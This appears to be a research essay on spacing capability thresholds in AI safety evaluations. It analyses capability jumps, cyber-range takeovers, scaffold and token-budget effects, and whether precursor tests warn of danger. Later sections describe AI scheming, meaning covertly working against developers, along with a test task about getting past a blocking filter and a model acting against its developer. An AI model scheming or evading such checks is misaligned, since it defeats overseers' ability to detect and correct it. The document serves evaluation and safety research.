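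The trend also obscures a limit on what more frequent testing can achieve. At an 89-day doubling time, a three-month interval should contain one doubling, but the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was at least 1.2 doublings. An outside evaluator with access only to released models can't reduce J below the largest step between releases. The developer can, because it can test the model during training.

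The pace may also change as AI takes over more AI research, which is the hardest part of J for outsiders to forecast. When METR examined the question with privileged access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against that evidence.

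### Running out of ladder

METR's task set has the same problem as AISI's. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. It put the model at 16 hours or more, which is at least 0.4 doublings above Opus 4.6, and the true jump could be several times as large.

The doubling time made the shortage predictable. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every four months, the frontier would pass 16 hours within about 50 days. To measure six months of progress from 12 hours, METR would have needed reliable results up to about 34 hours at that pace, or about 50 hours if the horizon doubled every 89 days. Harder tiers therefore have to be ready a whole interval before testers first need them.

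The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, so the model's gain over Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 4.5 doublings. That range is too wide to give a sensible J.

METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list of missing models, and it warns readers not to treat its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. According to Newsroom America, METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

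### Smaller jumps on real research work

Most of these tasks have a result that a machine can check, which may make the jumps look larger than they are in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, instead estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

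These two groups are difficulty tiers one doubling apart, so the earlier method for time horizons applies, at least roughly. Placing each group at its midpoint and drawing a logistic curve through the two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months.

The curve also became shallower, from about 0.7 logits per doubling to about 0.5, so the size of the jump depends on the pass mark. The horizon grew by 1.9 doublings at a 35% success rate, but by only about 0.4 at 80%, from 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are extrapolated far below the two-hour tasks and could easily be wrong, but they are consistent in direction with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

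Two evaluators with different pass marks could therefore look at the same agents and disagree about whether a jump had happened.

OpenAI's averages cover very uneven skills. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR found similar unevenness in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A ladder for automated AI research built only from coding tasks would record steady jumps while a necessary skill stayed near zero. Worse for safety, it would miss the jump when that skill improved.

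### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It is the clearest case of a new training method changing the pace of progress, so it helps show whether such a change arrives as one large jump.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the step from GPT-4 to o1 looks modest. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, a rise of 16.5 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year. At the earlier pace, the score would have risen by 14 points between the two models, 2.5 fewer than it did. At roughly 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, that difference is half a doubling.

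GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, about 13 points above where the old pace would have led. That gap equals more than two and a half doublings and built up over two years of faster growth. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals when it came out, so a line that starts there probably understates both figures.

Epoch AI's fit puts the start of the faster growth five months before o1-preview, although such dates are uncertain. The index also averages many benchmarks, so it would dilute a jump concentrated in a few skills.

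METR's results on software tasks show a much larger step over the same period. On its newer task set, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, reached about 57 minutes in February 2025. That is 3.5 doublings in just over nine months, compared with 1.5 at the long-run pace of one per 196 days. Other models came out in between, so no single release accounts for the whole gain. But an evaluator who tested only these two models could have seen a jump from below the warning level to above the danger threshold, even with a buffer of three doublings between them.

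Some of the 3.5 doublings may reflect the unit of measurement rather than a real gain in capability, because 2.6 of them lie between 5 and 30 minutes, within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. A developer estimating the largest plausible jump from past data should check whether it happened in a range where difficulty barely rises before using it to set a buffer higher up the ladder.

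More recently, progress outpaced a forecast of how well models can reason without writing anything down. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models could complete when they had to answer immediately, with no written chain of thought. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the forecast, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. One release therefore came close to a level that the forecast placed about three years later. The forecast came from a trend fitted to several years of data, and a developer would choose J in much the same way.

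### One attack in 32 steps

AISI's *cyber ranges* are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. AISI then received a version of the same model saved later in its development, which finished in 6 of 10. The later version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before.

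If AISI had scored the range only as pass or fail, Opus 4.6 would have had the same result as GPT-4o, a model almost two years older. The step counts show the difference between them. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's chart, GPT-4o's progress flattened out early, while the newest models kept advancing as they used more tokens. The 16 of 32 steps completed in February gave evaluators some warning that a full takeover might be one or two models away.

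Average step counts can also mislead. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three finished attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the gain in the average came from a few attempts that got past whatever stopped the others. A typical attempt had changed much less than the average suggests, while the chance of a complete takeover had changed much more.

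A simple calculation helps explain why the final result can move so fast. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A 3.7% chance of failure at each step gives a 30% chance of finishing, and a 1.6% chance of failure gives 60%. Cutting the failure rate by little more than half therefore doubles the number of takeovers. On the same assumptions, a model averaging 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, should finish about one attempt in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of ten. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it may have been unlucky, but the steps probably aren't equally hard, with at least one difficult stretch after the halfway point. A tier boundary would be most useful just before such a stretch.

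Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and finished 9 of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have finished at least three more than the older one by chance about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI built the Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections that come before the industrial ones. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could carry out industrial attacks, though on a pass-or-fail ladder the failure would have looked like a lack of that ability.

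Sources disagree on whether GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 2 or 3 of 10 attempts. I think 3 is the better figure to use because AISI, which ran the tests, reports it in its May 2026 post. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* repeats it. The Decoder labels the model in AISI's chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the two figures may refer to different versions of the model, but AISI's text refers simply to GPT-5.5. A difference of one attempt in ten doesn't affect how far apart the tiers should be.

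The newer checkpoint matters more for the assessment interval. AISI reported its two sets of results for Mythos Preview about a month apart and concluded that notable jumps can happen without a new model release. A rule that requires tests only when a developer announces a new model could have missed the rise from 3 finished attempts to 6 and the first success on Cooling Tower.

Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims say GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, two companies reached a similar level within weeks, which would suggest that Mythos Preview's jump reflected progress across the field and that other developers should expect jumps of this size too.

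### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's policy has two levels. High requires safeguards before a model's release, and Critical also requires them during development. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, the first of its models to get that label at launch. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had not established that the model had reached that level. On 7 August it wrote that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model.

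The whole move took about seven months. The first two dates, which are 183 days apart, may be the better comparison, because both mark when OpenAI was unwilling to rule out a level. At the doubling times above, 183 days is 1.3 doublings on AISI's cyber trend and 2.1 on METR's trend since 2024. An assessor testing every six months who found the first model at High would have found the next one possibly at Critical, with nothing in between.

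OpenAI released several models in those months, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Any model between High and Critical could only be labeled High, so the labels didn't show how fast models were approaching Critical. AISI's range gave a sign of this when GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI published that result in May, more than three months before OpenAI placed Astra at Critical.

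## How much results change when the model stays the same

Evaluators measure a model together with a scaffold, a token budget and a reasoning setting, and changing any of these can change the result without retraining. The record of successive models attributes each result to the model alone. In the buffer condition, T − W ≥ kJ + e, the gain from a better setup belongs in e if that setup already existed when evaluators ran their tests, because they understated the model's capability. It belongs in J if someone builds the setup afterwards, because the model then moves up the ladder between assessments.

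### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for these gains, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model is trained with compute C and then improved with some technique after training. If a model without the technique would need an estimated training compute of C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C.

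Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

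Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. An agent scaffold gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, but made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

Davidson and colleagues drew these figures from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single one. The figures are also specific to particular benchmarks. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction following and no gain on many other language benchmarks. Extra training compute tends to help everywhere, so a technique with a gain of 5 usually helps less overall than five times the compute.

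On a ladder whose tasks happen to suit the technique, though, a fivefold gain would use up about 90% of Anthropic's original 6x buffer, measured on a logarithmic scale. By the rough conversion used earlier for that buffer, a fivefold gain is worth 0.8 to 1.4 doublings and a twentyfold gain 1.4 to 2.5. Anthropic informally estimates that all improvements after pretraining together give a 3x gain per year, and at that rate a 5x gain would take about a year and a half. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's is an average over time and Davidson and colleagues measured each technique where it worked well. If the ladder is narrow, the buffer has to cover the gain a technique gives on tasks that suit it.

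*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a larger gain in cyber testing. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities in one category of memory errors. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

Going from 5% to 71% is a gain of 3.8 logits. Nobody has measured how fast success on these tasks falls with task length, so converting this gain to doublings of task length is very uncertain. The gain equals 1.9 doublings on the steep curve from the earlier examples (2 logits per doubling) and 9.4 on the shallow one (0.41). Even the lower figure is nearly two-thirds of a three-doubling buffer. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities, since a failure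 may only reflect a weak scaffold. But one narrow test with a poor starting setup can't show how large the error usually is.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens seldom helped much, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from their mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

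AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. At that rate, if evaluators set a pass mark of 10%, the model would fail with 2 million tokens and pass with about 4 million.

AISI later reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the frontier's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's from around 40 minutes to 4 hours. These gains of 2.8 and 2.6 doublings would use up most of a three-doubling buffer. At AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.7 months, 2.8 doublings is 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the suite's longest task is still the 12-hour one AISI described in May, but the 4-hour figure is well within the suite's range.

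Most of this gain belongs in e, because an attacker could already afford the larger budget. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week of work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the upper tiers look harder than they are. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

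Anterola and colleagues, citing the paper on that attack, write that success rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The 59% is probably a gain in steps completed, because AISI's curves plot steps and no model before 2026 finished the attack. If so, a model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens would complete about 16 with 100 million, or about 1.8 more steps for each doubling of the budget.

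In a broader AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that some models do level off. They counted a model as still improving if its gain from the last doubling of its budget was equivalent to at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it was too weak to get further, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high but incomplete score. On a suite of 71 separate cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

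McFadyen and colleagues also tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cyber. They used one simple scaffold, kept reasoning effort high, and made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the study's own cap.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Average gain (points) |
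|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. Scores on the medical benchmark barely rose even though its usual budget is small, so a low budget isn't always a problem. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

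Feedback also affected how much models gained from a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they did not. An attacker can often see immediately whether an intrusion worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks. The same increase in tokens might therefore use up more of the buffer in cyber tests than in biological ones.

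Within cyber, the effect depends on the model and the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash had clear room to gain from larger budgets on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, but GPT-5.5 needed only the lower budget for most of the tasks it could solve. On a test of defensive investigation, a larger budget helped DeepSeek little.

### Reasoning effort and memory on ARC-AGI-3

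Many developers let users set how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model at six levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses, which separates the effect of effort from the effect of the harness. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

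| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort barely mattered, but scores so close to 100% leave no room to see a difference. The harness had the larger effect overall. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

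I would not convert this gap into logits or doublings, because the scores are not success rates. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark scores each level of a puzzle by dividing the actions a human needed by the actions the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, but a model that matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest could get the same score. The rise to 99.9% might therefore be a moderate gain in efficiency or a large gain in the number of puzzles solved.

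The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

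OpenAI had an interest in a better score. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any user of a developer's API can switch on, but not harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. Both settings were already part of OpenAI's products, so the official score understated the performance available to ordinary users. In a dangerous-capability test, that understatement would be an error in e.

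Comparing models on different harnesses can also distort estimates of J. TNW notes that widely shared comparisons, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Whether scaffold gains are shrinking

Much of the evidence that gains from scaffolding are shrinking comes from coding. On SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, AISI compared the best outside scaffolds with a simple agent that used the strongest model of the time. The scaffolds' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since narrowed. AISI doesn't claim to know why. Models may need less help, the benchmark may have few hard tasks left, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models.

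A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), shows the same narrowing. Depending on the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 33.6% and 53.6% of coding tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 resolved between 73.2% and 77.6%.

Several tests of newer models have found small differences too:

- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two commercial scaffolds against METR's own. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.
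- Researchers ran GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 with three scaffolds each in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Only one of the six pairs of scaffolds differed significantly, by 1.7 points. With a third model, Inkling, one scaffold trailed the others by 5.8 to 7.5 points.
- In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 differed by 0 to 8 points across three scaffolds on 50 tasks.
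- DeepSeek ran one of its own models in eight scaffold configurations and describes its performance as robust in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

Gaps are still large in other comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point difference between two scaffolds with Opus 4.5, and much larger differences from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold.

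The same percentage-point change reflects a different-sized effect at different heights on the curve, so the table gives the results in logits. The doublings are only rough because they use the same two slopes as before, which don't come from these benchmarks.

| Model | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Gain (logits) | Doublings at slope 2 | Doublings at slope 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
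| GPT-4 Turbo, memory-error test | 5% | 71% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 33.6% | 53.6% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 at medium effort, HAL | 12% | 46% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HAL | 34% | 68% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, coding | 73.2% | 77.6% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The narrowing in the survey remains after the conversion, so scores nearing 100% don't fully explain it. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out within two months of each other but sit at opposite ends of the recent range. The size of the gain seems to depend more on which scaffolds researchers compare than on how new the model is. HAL's figures include a general-purpose scaffold that may be poor at these tasks, whereas the survey compares scaffolds built for coding.

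The most direct test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), ran five recent models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The researchers predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, by as much as 28 points on one subset. A multi-agent scaffold had an advantage on those questions only with the Anthropic models. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold that did little for one model will do little for the next.

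Scaffolds also agree more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. The estimate was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on a web-browsing one, although the true value for the second could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, which is another reason not to base a warning level on one or two tasks.

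Scaffolds change how many tokens a solution takes, even where success rates barely change. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. The largest difference in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* was fortyfold, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases where efficiency varied a hundredfold. Where success still rises with the token budget, a scaffold that halves the tokens needed has the same effect as doubling the budget. In AISI's cyber results, using 20 times the tokens increased the time horizon by 2.8 doublings, or about 0.65 per doubling of tokens. If that rate holds for a more efficient scaffold, halving token use would add about 0.65 doublings to the time horizon of a model tested under a fixed token cap.

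Gains from larger budgets, unlike those from scaffold design, appear to be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. I think that scaffold gains have shrunk on familiar coding tasks but that nobody has shown a general decline, and that a developer who cut its buffer because of the coding results would be taking a risk in cyber.

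### Writing the budget and harness into a threshold

Anterola and colleagues argue that a capability threshold has to specify the token budget and harness, because otherwise the same model can be above or below it depending on how many tokens the tester allows. A model reaches their lowest cyber threshold when its rate of complete takeovers in AISI's network attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers would use 100 million tokens per attempt, a fixed harness, and a number of attempts decided in advance.

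To avoid acting on a lucky result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the exact method they choose, a single success meets this requirement, so it offers no protection against luck. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts: a model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross it with a probability of 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50.

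Fixing the setup still prevents a company from staying under the threshold by testing with a small budget. It also lets outside auditors repeat the test and lets evaluators compare results from successive models, which they need to do to estimate J. But a budget chosen today may poorly predict what attackers can spend a year from now.

Models can already use more than 100 million tokens. AISI cites a recent model that used up to 1 billion on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. At 0.65 doublings of time horizon per doubling of tokens, going from 100 million to 1 billion would add about 2.2 doublings. That would use up almost three-quarters of a three-doubling buffer without any change to the model. This extrapolation may be too high, since Mythos Preview levelled off on the network attack before 100 million tokens, but a developer can't know beforehand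 whether its next model will level off too. A time-based trigger such as Anthropic's former six-month rule would prompt a new test but wouldn't determine which token budget to use.

Testers could instead fix the budget in money. As tokens get cheaper, the same sum buys more of them, so the test would keep pace with what attackers can afford, but results from different years would be harder to compare. Irregular's *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, could help testers choose the sum. AISI reports that on difficult tasks, cost per success falls as the budget rises, then climbs again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a reasonable guess at what a cost-conscious attacker would spend, though a government might spend far more.

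AISI is also trying to define the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Neither method is ready to replace large-budget tests on cyber tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the highest budget.

A fixed harness also goes out of date. Within four months of ARC-AGI-3's launch, its official harness was understating what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Chollet's ban on custom harnesses makes sense for comparing general intelligence, but an attacker can build one for a single purpose. Such a harness may not work elsewhere, but it would still threaten the system it was built for. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

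ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses side by side, and evaluators could do something similar on a capability ladder. They could measure J by running every model with the same fixed budget and harness, then judge how close the newest model is to the danger threshold by running it with the best scaffold and largest budget they can manage. The gap between the newest model's two results would show how much the fixed setup understates its capability. That gap would not account for scaffolds that nobody has built yet, so the buffer would need an extra allowance for them.

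## Whether lower tiers give warning of higher ones

Every calculation of buffer width so far depends on the assumption that a model reaches the warning level before the danger threshold. Bova and colleagues' detection model includes this assumption because it places all the tests on one line. If a model can acquire the dangerous ability without first passing the lower tier, a wide buffer gives no protection.

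### Three scenarios

Developers' policies rely on *precursor* capabilities, lesser abilities that a model is expected to acquire before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways this can turn out. In the intended scenario, evaluators detect the precursor early enough for the developer to strengthen its safeguards before the model acquires the dangerous ability. In the second, the gap between the two abilities is narrower than expected, and the model acquires the dangerous one before the next scheduled test. In the third, the two appear together, perhaps because a single change produces both, and the developer gets no warning.

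In the second scenario, the buffer is narrower than the jump. This is a familiar problem, and a developer can fix it by testing more often or lowering the warning level. Extra tiers help only by prompting an earlier test. But it is hard to tell when the buffer is too narrow. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that no method exists for predicting the size of the gap, or even for showing that there is one.

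Neither remedy works in the third scenario, because if one change brings both abilities, even evaluators who test every day will find both on the same day. A better scaffold could be such a change. If a more dangerous task had been 2 logits harder than the memory errors in Project Naptime and had gained as much from the scaffold, success on it would have risen from 0.7% to 25% at the same moment as success on the memory errors rose.

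Tests can still detect the danger once it exists, and how much that helps depends on the threat. If the threat is people misusing a model, a thorough test before release is early enough, provided nobody steals the model first. If the threat is the model acting against its developer, Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test after training may be too late, because training the model and using it internally could already cause the harm.

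A model might also become dangerous without first gaining the skills that lower tiers test. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are predictable, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they say that nobody can currently establish such an order rigorously, and that an AI system may reach a dangerous result by a route no human would take. More tiers of the same kind would not help in that case, because the model could bypass all of them.

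Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify assumptions like these, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They say many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the rule would be very strict if regulators applied it today. Evaluators could earn some confidence through a record of accurate forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt there will be enough generations of models to build that record before models become dangerous.

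### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

One of the few direct checks is Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). *Scheming* here means that an AI system covertly works against its developers or users to pursue a goal of its own. In May 2024, Apollo Research built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what somebody else knows, two abilities that it considered necessary for scheming. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with the aims of its developers or users.

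Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how much help the instructions gave. In one self-reasoning test, a model must write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. The easy version explains the filter and names the file that controls it, while the hard version gives no hint. Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on every test and asked whether results on the earlier set would have given warning of results on the later one.

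Within each set, the tiers were mostly in the right order. From easy to medium, scores fell on 75.9% of the precursor comparisons and rose on 8.3%. On the scheming tests, they fell on 55.3% and rose on 7.9%. The remaining comparisons in both sets were ties. At the hard level many models scored zero on both sets, so the top tier separated them poorly.

Apollo Research then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm, meaning that no model below the precursor threshold was above the scheming threshold. It tried a ten-by-ten grid of thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs had few exceptions, but they were often almost trivial, such as a precursor threshold of 0.32 paired with a scheming threshold of 0.85. Many pairs had exceptions when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming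 scores, even though Apollo Research could choose the best comparison with hindsight.

A precursor task should be easier than the ability it precedes. This mostly held for the easy and medium versions, but not for the hard ones. Apollo Research thinks its hard precursor tasks depended on one unexpected insight, such as noticing that something was altering the model's own output, which even very capable models missed. A developer that saw a model fail the hard precursor would have been wrongly reassured, because the model could already have the ability the task was meant to warn of.

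Part of the poor fit may come from the scheming tests, which measure willingness as well as ability. Scores on the precursor tests correlated strongly with general capability (0.82), while scores on the scheming tests correlated only weakly (0.41, not statistically significant). If a model can scheme but seldom does, a warning from the precursor tests would look like a false alarm. Apollo Research describes the work as a small piece of evidence from one suite and less rigorous than a published paper, but considers the precursor tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

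It advises measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible and building a precursor test only when that fails. Direct measurement removes the doubt about whether a precursor is relevant. However, a model that passes a direct test already has the ability, so the test needs some grading to give advance notice. Easier versions of the dangerous task are one option, and the low rate of reversals within Apollo Research's sets gives them some support. But these versions should require less ability without making the model more willing to do the task. The easy scheming tests told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, which probably made it more willing to scheme as well as more able.

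### Warnings from inside a model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for the warning in a model's internal structure, whereas Apollo Research compared one kind of behaviour with another. Howe studied *induction*, the ability to predict B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. Small models acquire it abruptly during training. Before they do, one of their components usually starts to track which token came just before each position, and induction builds on that component.

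Howe trained 45 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in their random starting values. The other 15 could not learn induction, because ten were trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer.

Howe scored each warning as a forecast. An alarm could go off only once per run, got no credit if the ability had already appeared, and counted as false if the ability never appeared. Howe chose thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 5%, with at least five runs in which the ability never appeared on each side of every data split. Howe required lead time alongside accuracy because a rule that only detects the change as it happens can still rank runs perfectly.

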